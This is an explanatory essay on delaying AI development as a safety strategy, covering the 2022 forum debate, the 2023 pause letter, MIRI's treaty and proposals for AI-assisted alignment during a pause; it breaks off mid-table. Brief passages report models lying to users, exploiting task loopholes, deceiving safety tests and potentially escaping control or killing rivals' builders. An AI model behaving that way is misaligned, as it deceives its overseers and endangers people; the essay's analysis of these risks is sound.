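# Buying time as a strategy for AI safety: what it requires and how it can fail

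## What buying time means and how the argument began

Buying time is a strategy in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People who pursue it try to delay dangerous AI capabilities, rather than make AI systems safe directly, so that researchers have more time to solve safety problems and governments have more time to prepare. Examples include an open letter asking companies to stop training new systems for six months, and a test whose alarming result persuades a company to hold back a product.

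Anthropic, the maker of Claude and one of the largest AI companies, has now adopted a version of the idea. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's behaviour.

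Any attempt to buy time depends on a theory of change, meaning the chain of causes that is to lead from an action to its goal. The chain here has four links:

1. An action delays dangerous capabilities.
2. The delay holds: rivals do not simply do the work instead, and developers do not make up the lost ground as soon as it ends.
3. Someone does useful work in the time gained.
4. That work changes what developers build.

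Anthropic's six weeks show how much each link requires. Putting off a training run delays one company, but it delays the arrival of dangerous systems only if no competitor was about to produce the same thing. The security and alignment staff then have to use those weeks to finish something they would not have finished otherwise, and the company has to put the result into the model, even if that makes the model slower or more expensive. If any link fails, the strategy fails. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the strategy would work about one time in four.

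### The vocabulary

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Capabilities are what a system can do, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose, and capabilities research makes systems able to do more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ people to do both kinds of work. Much of the older writing on the subject focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

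A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company makes one in a training run, in which thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers. Training compute is the total amount of calculation in that run. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and outsiders can estimate it, so people who want to limit AI often define the limit as an amount of training compute.

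A developer or a government can delay AI by halting, pausing or pacing its development. A halt is an open-ended stop to frontier development. A pause is a stop intended to end on a certain date or when a condition is met. Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them. In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a slower pace instead.

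Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defined slowing down more broadly. Her definition includes a general fall in the speed of progress, for example because funding declines, a shift of people and money from risky projects to other AI work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until researchers can be confident that those systems are safe. A safety rule that incidentally delays developers therefore counts as slowing AI down, even if nobody who wrote it wanted slowness for its own sake.

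A lead is how many months one developer or country is ahead of the next. A developer burns its lead when it slows down alone and uses those months for safety work. End time is the period just before dangerous systems exist, when the systems available for study are most like the dangerous ones.

### The case made in November 2022

For a long time, people who worried about AI catastrophe paid little attention to delay. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, recalled that her colleagues were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence but dismissed as delusional the idea of persuading people not to build a dangerous one. She had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research down, but she objected that the community was more willing to be ambitious about design than about persuasion.

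In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. Wasil also posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum under his first name (Akash, 2022). Until a few months earlier, the three had encouraged almost every technically able person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they thought that about 40–60% of alignment researchers should work on buying time, up from the roughly 20% they estimated already did. They also wanted 20–40% of community-builders, who recruit and organise people for the field, to work on it, up from about 10%.

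They stated three assumptions: AGI would probably arrive in 5 to 15 years, alignment was hard, and existing approaches to it seemed unlikely to work. A reader who expects alignment to be easy has much less reason to want the extra time.

Their first reason was that delaying AGI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, while spending a year on alignment research adds only one person's work. Their second was that some delays would add time when it is most useful, in the period shortly before AGI, which they called "end time".

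Larsen and colleagues' third reason was that buying time calls for skills that more people have, such as designing experiments, strengthening existing ideas and explaining them well. They believed that a few people account for most of the progress in alignment research, and found it plausible that the top researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher. Impact in buying time seemed to them less concentrated, so a median researcher who might never produce a new approach to alignment could still buy a month for the people who would. They therefore exempted anyone with a promising research agenda, or a fair chance of becoming one of the best, from their advice to switch.

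Delay would also have side benefits. Companies that took the danger seriously might trust one another more, race less, and accept a higher "alignment tax", the extra cost of building a system safely.

They proposed to buy time through persuasion. They argued that the date of AGI depends largely on how worried the leaders and researchers at AI companies are, and on whether those people have feasible ways to act on their worry. Concerned companies with concrete options would do less capabilities research, publish less of it, make agreements with each other and hesitate before deployment. They cited PaLM, a Google language model, as an example of the effect of publishing. Its developers had gained about 15% in speed from a change in how the model's layers run. They reasoned that PaLM would have been slower by about that much if nobody had published the technique.

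The actions they had in mind were mostly modest. In the first post they singled out conversations and conferences with staff at AI companies, papers that turn theoretical worries into experiments on real models, and the Evaluations Project, in which Beth Barnes's team was developing tests for dangerous behaviour. A companion post, *Ways to buy time*, contains a longer list:

- direct outreach to AGI researchers, in writing and one to one
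- new resources that make the arguments about extinction risk more concrete
- demonstrations of alignment failures in existing models
- attempts to break the alignment proposals that companies expect to rely on
- events that bring company researchers and outside alignment researchers together
- support for the safety and governance teams inside companies
- safety standards for companies, such as limits on what they publish or agreements to help a rival instead of racing it

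Several items on the list are technical research. Someone who shows that a model deceives its users has produced an alignment finding and perhaps also given a company a reason to wait. One commenter on the first post estimated that, under so broad a definition, close to half of the alignment community was already buying time. Another commenter, David Johnston, asked why the three did not call it "persuading AI researchers", since delay was only one of the possible results. The broad definition makes the recommended percentages hard to interpret, and they rested only on judgement. Larsen and colleagues mentioned a rough calculation in which one hour of a researcher's time yielded the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of research, but they had not published it and were already revising it.

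### One more researcher or one more person buying time

In a comment on Akash's copy, Linch estimated that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world and perhaps 30,000 people advancing capabilities. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also treats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers as plausible. Linch wrote that, naively, buying time is then 100 times less efficient per person than alignment research, so someone would have to be 100 times better at buying time than at research before switching made sense. Linch suspected that this reasoning left something out.

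One way to get the factor of 100 is to assume that each side progresses in proportion to its headcount. Adding one researcher to the 300 working on alignment then raises that effort by 1/300, while persuading one of the 30,000 capabilities workers to quit lowers theirs by 1/30,000.

Emrik, another commenter, thought that the number of capabilities workers doesn't affect the comparison. The total amount of alignment work is the number of researchers times the rate at which they work times the time they have left. Raising any of the three by some proportion raises the total by the same proportion. An average researcher among 300 contributes about 0.3% of the work, so a person who buys time breaks even by adding 0.3% of a year, or a little over a day, for every year they work.

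The same condition can cover a whole career. Suppose that *n* years remain before transformative AI, that *p* people work on alignment, and that one person's efforts would delay the technology by *m* years. Buying time is the better choice if

*m* × *p* > *n*

With 300 researchers and ten years to go, a person who spent the whole decade buying time would need to achieve a delay of about twelve days. Emrik assumed that the person is an average researcher and that the two kinds of work do not affect each other.

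Emrik's calculation that twelve days of delay is enough is compatible with Linch's hundredfold disadvantage, which measures how hard that delay is to get. If progress does follow headcount, then gaining one three-hundredth of a year within a year means cancelling one three-hundredth of the capabilities effort, or the output of 100 of the 30,000 workers. One person would therefore have to offset the work of 100 people, which is the same factor of 100 that Linch finds.

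Linch answered Emrik along these lines, arguing that big companies would use a safety technique that was as simple to install as a free software package, and might even be grateful for it. Asking people not to build AGI goes against their interests, and it takes more effort the more people have a stake in the outcome. Emrik replied that a good argument can also reach more people in a larger field. Neither had data. The factor of 100 seems to be a bigger problem for some actions than for others. Nobody can persuade 100 engineers a year to quit, but a test result that stops one training run may idle several hundred people at once.

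Max Clarke suggested smaller numbers, with perhaps only 30 people really pushing the frontier of alignment and 3,000 pushing the frontier of capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so nothing changes for those 30, but the other 270 alignment researchers would give up little by leaving research. Each of them would have to influence about 11 capabilities workers, which Clarke called a very big "if". If the pace of capabilities work instead depends on about 30 executives and research leaders, there is one for each frontier alignment researcher. The hundredfold penalty then disappears, and success depends on whether anyone can get those particular leaders to listen.

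Emrik's condition can also take the heavy tail into account. Suppose that 30 researchers each do 50 times as much as any of the other 270. One of the 270 then contributes so little of the total that five hours of delay would match a year of their work, while one of the 30 would need about ten days. This is the strongest part of the 2022 argument, and it supports the advice that different people should do different things.

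The argument has a weakness, which Emrik also noticed. Buying time depends on social influence, which tends to go to people who already have some. If the ability to delay AI is as unequally distributed as the ability to do research, the median researcher may be unable to gain even the five hours. Emrik first described the multiplier as perhaps the most important thing they had ever read on the forum, but later added a note saying they had become substantially less optimistic.

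### Early time and end time

Larsen and colleagues thought some months of delay were worth more than others, a difference this arithmetic ignores. They imagined a company about to deploy a system that could improve itself into something transformative. A test exposes misaligned behaviour, and the company stops and warns its competitors. In the months that follow, the alignment field is as large and knowledgeable as it has ever been. Researchers know which kind of system they have to align, and they have powerful AI assistants. The three thought that a year of research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022.

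When a company merely publishes less, or loses a few researchers to other work, the field gains time, including time for research that people have to do one step after another, but it doesn't gain the assistants or the knowledge of what the final systems look like. The commenter jskatt asked how added time could come "later" when every delay pushes back the same date. The difference is in which systems researchers can work with during the added months.

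In a comment on Larsen and colleagues' original post, Mau argued that slowing down today might buy early time by using up end time, a conclusion the three had not drawn. Suppose a cautious company has a six-month lead, about what Larsen and colleagues credited to the leading developers over less careful ones. If it stops for six months now, it gains six months of ordinary research, but near the end it has no lead left, and any pause would let a rival overtake it. On the estimate that a month near the end is worth 5 to 10 early months, the six months it gave up were worth 30 to 60 of the early months it gained.

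The trade-off arises only when the careful developer slows down alone. If all companies stop publishing their methods, the whole field slows and the lead stays the same. Mau therefore favoured standards, regulation and coordination that would restrain everyone at the critical moment.

Larsen and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accepted that slowing the most cautious companies could let a reckless one get there first, and Larsen considered this the strongest argument against buying time. They replied that most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a somewhat lower chance that the right company gets there first in return for a higher chance that a solution exists by then. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard could reasonably make that trade, but it is a poor one if the careful company would probably solve alignment anyway.

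Grace recorded a more radical use of the same idea among the reasons people gave her for not slowing down. If safety work goes best just before dangerous AI arrives, the right plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, quickly, and stop there.

### Attempts that backfire

A separate group of critics thought that many actions meant to delay AI would speed it up or do other damage.

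Habryka, whose comment became the most prominent reply on LessWrong, expected the world to become a lot worse if more people followed the advice, though he counted buying time among the best candidates for his own work. He argued that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want to take part in building it. In his view, talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had very limited success and mainly helped build AGI faster. He also thought campaigners would be tempted to exaggerate, which drives honest people away and confuses everyone else about the subject. Vague public concern about safety could easily turn into a fight over who controls the technology.

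Clarke argued that unsuccessful alignment research leaves the world roughly as it was, while bad outreach may annoy mainstream machine-learning researchers so much that they refuse to cooperate later. Because most people who act on a popular recommendation will not be especially skilled, Clarke considered research the safer thing to recommend widely. RobertM disputed that research is so harmless. He wrote that quite a lot of capabilities progress had come out of work that began as alignment research, and gave OpenAI as the example.

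The most detailed criticism came in a comment on *Ways to buy time* by Rohin, who worked at an AI company. Rohin thought about half of the listed actions were harmful if done poorly, and believed that people were doing them poorly. Rohin considered the other half excellent, but thought the way to do them was to join the safety and governance teams inside AI companies. Rohin had also tested at least 19 people by asking them to make the case for working on AI alignment. Two of them gave an argument that Rohin did not find clearly flawed, and from this Rohin guessed that perhaps 50 people in the world could give one.

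The test was informal and had a single demanding judge, and one reply objected that people could learn to make the case within a few months if they tried. Still, the numbers weaken the case for the recommendation. Raising the share of time-buyers from 20% to 50% of 300 researchers means finding 90 more. If outreach needs people who can defend the argument against an expert, and only 50 exist, most of the new recruits would be doing the outreach that the critics feared.

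Larsen and colleagues had warned from the start of "serious downside risks". In the companion post they endorsed many of Habryka's concerns and asked readers to contact them before trying anything risky. They suggested that most newcomers should demonstrate alignment failures, write better resources or test existing proposals, because projects with little downside could take on the most people. Rohin was also unconvinced by the demonstrations, because the one that spread furthest would probably not be the most accurate. These replies weaken the advice to move half the field more than they weaken the break-even calculation. A small delay is worth a great deal, but an individual can infer little from that about whether their own attempt would cause one.

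### The 2023 letter and the positions that followed

Nearly everything on the 2022 list was aimed at people inside AI companies. Mau objected that the list neglected governments, which could change competition law to let companies agree on safety measures, or act directly against a company that refuses to cooperate. The argument became public on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories included the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as The Decoder reported in *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*.

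The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Work on other AI systems could continue.

The signatories also said what the time was for. Companies and independent experts would agree on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers create regulators for AI, track large concentrations of computing power, settle who is liable for harm and fund safety research. The signatories thus described the third and fourth links of the chain in more detail than the 2022 posts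 had. This was far more work than anyone could finish in six months, and they did not say what should happen if it was unfinished by then.

No general pause followed. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate about a pause among people who all considered AI dangerous. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) sorted their views into five positions.

| Position | What stops, and until when | Main difficulty or premise |
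|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Training of the largest models, for a fixed term such as six months | Companies may need that long to prepare the next model anyway; hardware keeps improving and allows a sudden jump afterwards; developers who comply lose ground |
| Surgical pause | The leaders' most advanced work, just before dangerous AI, for slightly less than their lead | Nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is |
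| Regulatory pause | Frontier training, until a regulator can vet new models | Regulators tend to block good things along with bad ones, and a deceptive system might pass their tests |
| Total stop | All frontier development, with no date for resuming | Other countries carry on, and better methods and chips eventually put dangerous training within reach of small computers |
| No pause | Nothing | Assumes that alignment research is going well and that a pause would disrupt it or give the lead to China |

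The letter's signatories had asked for the simple pause, but the organisers could not find one participant to defend it. Alexander said this was because the letter had been a compromise, and people had signed it to support some stronger or more specific proposal of their own.

The surgical pause is a policy based on the argument about end time. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could pause without a treaty or a law, although either could help it buy more time. Supporters of the surgical pause admitted that they could not measure the distance to dangerous AI or the size of the lead nearly that precisely, and advised being very conservative about both. Alexander thought their reasoning implied that companies in 2023 should probably not begin a six-month pause right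 away.

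## A long halt, with the time spent on making people more capable

A surgical pause works only if somebody can tell how close dangerous AI is. People who want a long international halt think nobody can, so they want governments to stop frontier development everywhere before dangerous AI gets close, and to keep the halt in place for decades if necessary.

The best-known of them are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied alignment long before the big AI companies existed. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity will die out if anyone uses methods like today's to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. MIRI's Technical Governance Team then drafted a treaty based on this view. *An International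 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with a commentary on each article.

### Why a first attempt would probably fail

A modern AI model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of internal numbers set during training. Nobody can work out from those numbers why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal, so developers have to judge it mainly by how it behaves in tests. Good results are weak evidence of what it would do in a situation unlike its training, such as having enough power to overrule its developers.

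In most engineering, people learn from failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, and later aircraft are safer. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. A misaligned superintelligence might, for example, kill people to stop them from building a rival to it, leaving nobody to make a second attempt. They think humanity could probably survive the other dangers they list, such as economic collapse, war and AI-assisted biological weapons.

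As evidence that researchers are far from ready, they point out that much easier problems remain unsolved. In 2025, users could still trick leading models into producing material that developers had tried to block. Models also lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, although developers had tried hard to prevent this. These failures are good evidence that companies do not fully control their models, but weaker evidence about how long a solution would take.

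The case for a halt lasting decades rests on two other arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that alignment is solvable in principle, but only by people cleverer than today's geniuses. Scher and colleagues argue that because experts disagree about how hard the problem is, governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can shorten if research goes well. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. They also reject relying on AI systems to do the alignment research faster, calling it an irresponsible gamble.

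Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their argument doesn't depend on the book's view that disaster is nearly certain. They point to the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a persuasive argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that decades of delay are the right precaution, because that also depends on what people lose by waiting.

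### What the treaty would ban

MIRI had already published a preliminary version to accompany the book. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that people including members of the US Congress had asked what laws would help. The November 2025 text relies less on a powerful central authority than that version did, and more on the American and Chinese intelligence services.

The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto any decision of the treaty's technical body. Other countries would join for security and access to AI chips, or under pressure from sanctions. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country included because smaller agreements gain so little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States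 and China paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main limit is on training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers hand over code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
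| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, except for specific exemptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

This limit would be lower than what developers have already used. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much or train successors.

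Each country would then have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in data centres) and move it to a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the signatories would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty.

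Inspectors at the declared sites could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and repeating runs of declared work. If a country suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. To catch each other cheating, they would depend heavily on their own spies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

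### Restricting research, using force and ending the halt

A limit on compute alone would not last, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then train it in a week.

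The treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous work would also be illegal. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

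To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where former frontier researchers work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a handful of people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

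If a country tried to build ASI, others would normally begin with trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres, and the signatories would agree not to treat this as aggression. These measures would also apply to countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues state this explicitly because they think the threat makes the treaty work. They also forbid using enforcement as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

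The treaty has no expiry date. A country could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and others could still attack it if it then tried to build ASI. The halt could end once alignment researchers had a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed that their methods would work on ASI. Governments would also want controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues leave the details open. Because the Executive Council would have to agree on any fundamental change, either the United States or China could keep the halt going by refusing.

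Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks planning for the restart is one of the hardest parts of capability restraint, his term for any deliberate slowing, steering or stopping of AI development. He uses "green-lighting" for the step at which someone judges a project safe enough to continue. Rival countries would have to let an international body examine the methods behind their most valuable systems, and each would expect the others to steal its methods. An agreement that planned only for the stop would leave its signatories to face this problem later.

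### The proposal in 2026

In May, MIRI published a short version of the plan for a general audience, MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Checking that nobody is doing forbidden research may be the treaty's weakest point, and in June MIRI's governance team listed 28 ways to do it in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The team did not try to settle which research governments should forbid. In July, Scher and colleagues published the treaty paper in the proceedings of an AI safety conference. They repeated that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, that advances in AI could undermine it, and that the political will did not yet exist.

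Some politicians have begun to support the general idea. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 opinion piece by Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, described a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced that month to prohibit superintelligence and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti thought that merely slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the danger.

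Introducing a bill is much easier than concluding a treaty. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expected the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate only after an AI incident had killed people. Scher and colleagues expect governments to move gradually. In the path they sketch, the United States and China first make joint declarations, then notify each other of large training runs, and agree on binding limits only after testing ways to verify them.

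### How long it would take to enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith calls this "pause and enhance". Scientists would have to find a way to enhance intelligence, produce enhanced people, and then wait for those people to do the research. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade in all. The table breaks down the total for three routes. Its figures are illustrative guesses, and only the 25 years from conception to trained researcher has a firm basis.

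| Route | Years of research | Years of growing up or building | Years of alignment work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | 5–15 | 25 | 5–15 | 35–55 |
| Changes to living brains | 10–25 | 1–5 | 5–15 | 16–45 |
| Whole brain emulation | 15–40 | 2–5 | 1–5 | 18–50 |

Genetic selection means choosing embryos whose genes make high intelligence more likely. Clinics can already test and choose embryos, so the guess for how long the research would take starts at only five years. However, nobody has shown that selection could produce people well beyond today's geniuses. The main delay after the research is waiting for the children to grow up. Even if the first were conceived in 2027, they would start their careers in about 2052.

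Scientists might instead change the brains of adults, for example with gene therapy or implants. An adult who already knows mathematics and computer science could start work soon after treatment, so this could be the fastest biological route. It is speculative, because no known treatment raises a good researcher's abilities beyond present human limits. New medical treatments often take ten years or more to go from the laboratory to approval, and volunteers would risk the abilities that made them useful.

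Whole brain emulation means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and wants as the person did. Scientists would have to scan a human brain at very high resolution, learn how its parts behave and connect, and build a working simulation. Carlsmith reports growing optimism in the field, partly because some studies suggest that a map of a brain's connections may be enough to reproduce some of its behaviour. He still considers a trustworthy human emulation quite far away.

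Brain emulation is a tiny field, however. Carlsmith cites a 2025 estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and he thinks a massive increase in effort could make a major difference. Advanced AI could speed up the work further, though experiments on brain tissue would remain slow. Once one emulation worked, its makers could copy it and perhaps run it faster than a biological brain, so the final stage could be short. Genetically selected people, by contrast, would still think at human speed and would be few at first.

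Even on the most optimistic figures here, every route takes more than fifteen years. The United States could gain only six months by pausing alone, or a couple of years by pausing with China. Solving alignment this way therefore requires something like the full treaty to hold for decades, and Carlsmith doubts it could.

The treaty was also not designed around enhancement. Scher and colleagues say the world should use the halt to do alignment research and address social and economic disruption, misuse and concentrated power, but they don't mention making people more intelligent. They leave open whether governments should restrict connectomics, the mapping of connections in the brain, in case it leads to ASI. Brain emulation depends on that research. A working emulation also seems to fit the treaty's definition of AI, a computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning.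 Running many emulations would take a great deal of computing power, which the treaty would have to allow.

### Whether enhanced people would be safe

Carlsmith also doubts that cleverer people would necessarily be safer than AI. One reason to expect a misaligned AI to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, and this applies to people too. If small differences between an AI's values and ours could be disastrous once the AI had great power, then differences between people's values could be too. A government that produced a group of unusually intelligent people would also have to decide who controlled them, how to treat them fairly, and what their existence meant for everyone else.

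One reply is that enhanced people would at least start out human. They would grow up with families, share most human emotions, and depend on other people for food and shelter. A few dozen brilliant researchers could not easily take over a country. This reply is reasonable for genetic selection and modest changes to adult brains, but much weaker for emulations. A person who could be copied a million times and run at high speed would have several of the advantages that make a superintelligent AI dangerous, even with an ordinary person's values.

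The enhanced researchers might also have to study dangerous AI eventually, to test their theories on real systems. Governments would then again have to decide which experiments to allow and when to let development continue. Carlsmith acknowledges that the researchers could avoid this by abandoning conventional AI and creating brain emulations, which would then try to increase their own intelligence step by step without losing their original values. He suspects that this would be about as dangerous as aligning AI, or take too long.

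Despite these objections, enhancing people's judgement could be worth a long wait if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's researchers would fool themselves into trusting a plan that doesn't work. But their case depends on enhanced people being much better at alignment without being much more dangerous, which is untested because nobody has produced such people.

### Whether to give up technical research

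Larsen and colleagues wanted about half of alignment researchers to work on buying time, but Yudkowsky and Soares appear to go much further. According to a 2024 MIRI post quoted by Carlsmith, both men think humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside AI models, so Yudkowsky's full view may be less absolute.

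The argument follows from their other beliefs. If present researchers cannot solve alignment, their work will not save anyone, and it may do harm by helping developers build more capable systems or by making an unsafe plan look respectable. Only a halt would help, and even a small chance of getting one would justify devoting the whole field's effort to it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that last step depends on certainty. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 10% without a long halt and 90% with one, and campaigners could raise the chance of a halt from 2% to 3%. That would improve the overall chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points. The same people would do equally well in technical research if they could raise the chance of survival without a halt from 10% to slightly more than 10.8%. Someone who is sure that technical research cannot help will therefore choose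 the campaign, but the decision is much closer for someone who thinks it might help a little.

Carlsmith rejects this as a reason to abandon technical work. He accepts that concentrating on a ban would make sense if humanity could survive only through a ban lasting decades, but he sees no grounds for being confident of that. He thinks technical research could matter in many plausible situations, with or without a halt. A halt that collapsed after five years would save few people if researchers had spent those years only defending it.

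The campaigners Leahy and Gabe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused many people in AI safety of privately wanting all progress towards AGI to stop while publicly supporting milder rules that seemed more achievable. They called this lying and asked such people to say openly what they believed. One commenter, Daniel, answered that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. A researcher who agreed with Leahy and Gabe could publicly call for a halt and still do technical research.

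Technical work may also make a halt more likely. Scher and colleagues support their case for a halt with experiments in which researchers caught models lying and exploiting loopholes. If the whole field had moved to campaigning a few years earlier, it would have had less evidence to show governments.

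## A limited pause in which AI systems do alignment research

Enhancing people would take decades, and Carlsmith doubts that any halt could last that long. He and several other supporters of delay would settle for a pause of a few years in which AI systems do most of the alignment research. The pause would begin when models can do that research but cannot yet escape human control.

Carlsmith set out the general case in a March 2026 essay. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. He therefore thinks a large coalition of countries could limit computing power well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system that could end the world. Keeping this up for decades seems much harder to him, mainly because hidden projects would find better algorithms and need fewer chips.

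A few years is not long for human researchers, because they are slow and there are not many of them. If 300 people worked on alignment throughout a five-year pause, they would do 1,500 person-years of research. Developers can run many thousands of copies of an AI system at once, so the copies could do far more research in the same five years, provided they are good at it and do it honestly. Carlsmith also expects the first years of a pause to be the most useful, because researchers would solve the easier problems first.

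Using a pause to have AI systems do alignment research limits what governments can ban. Alignment researchers would need access to very capable models and enough computing power to run them in large numbers. An agreement that shut everything down would take away the tools meant to make the pause worthwhile.

### Permission at each new level

Each generation of models can bring new dangers, so an alignment method that works on one may fail on the next. For this reason, Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the old race resumes. He would keep the restrictions in force throughout and make developers get permission for every dangerous step. He would base this on responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their systems become more capable.

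Within one country, this green-lighting could work as follows:

1. A company wants to take a potentially dangerous step, such as a much larger training run.
2. It writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe enough.
3. It submits the safety case to a regulator that builds no AI itself. The regulator's staff may read the company's secrets but may not pass them on to competitors.
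4. If the regulator approves, the company takes that step. It needs a new safety case for the next one.

American regulators already work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines made by competing companies. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to produce safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and it should be illegal for them to proceed without a neutral party's approval. Companies could remain separate and keep competing, and the government could stop a project without taking control of it. He is fairly optimistic that this could work within one country, although he recognises that companies may gain too much influence over their regulator.

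The regulator would also have to decide how much safety to require. Some advocates of restraint want a formal proof or near-complete agreement among experts, but Carlsmith objects that requiring either ignores the risks of waiting. He would let the standard change if, for example, unapproved projects were catching up.

For example, suppose an approved project has a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe, and another year of safety work would reduce this to 2%. But during that year, there is a 5% chance that an illicit project finishes first, and such a project has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Waiting would then raise the total risk from 3% to 3.9%, so the regulator should let the approved project continue.

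The same flexibility gives companies a way to weaken the rules. Every developer can claim that a less careful rival is close behind, and outsiders will often find the claim hard to check. If a regulator accepted it too easily, developers could keep racing each other with the regulator's approval.

### How much time political will could buy

How long a pause can last depends partly on who is willing to enforce it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by level of political will. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

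| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | How they would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
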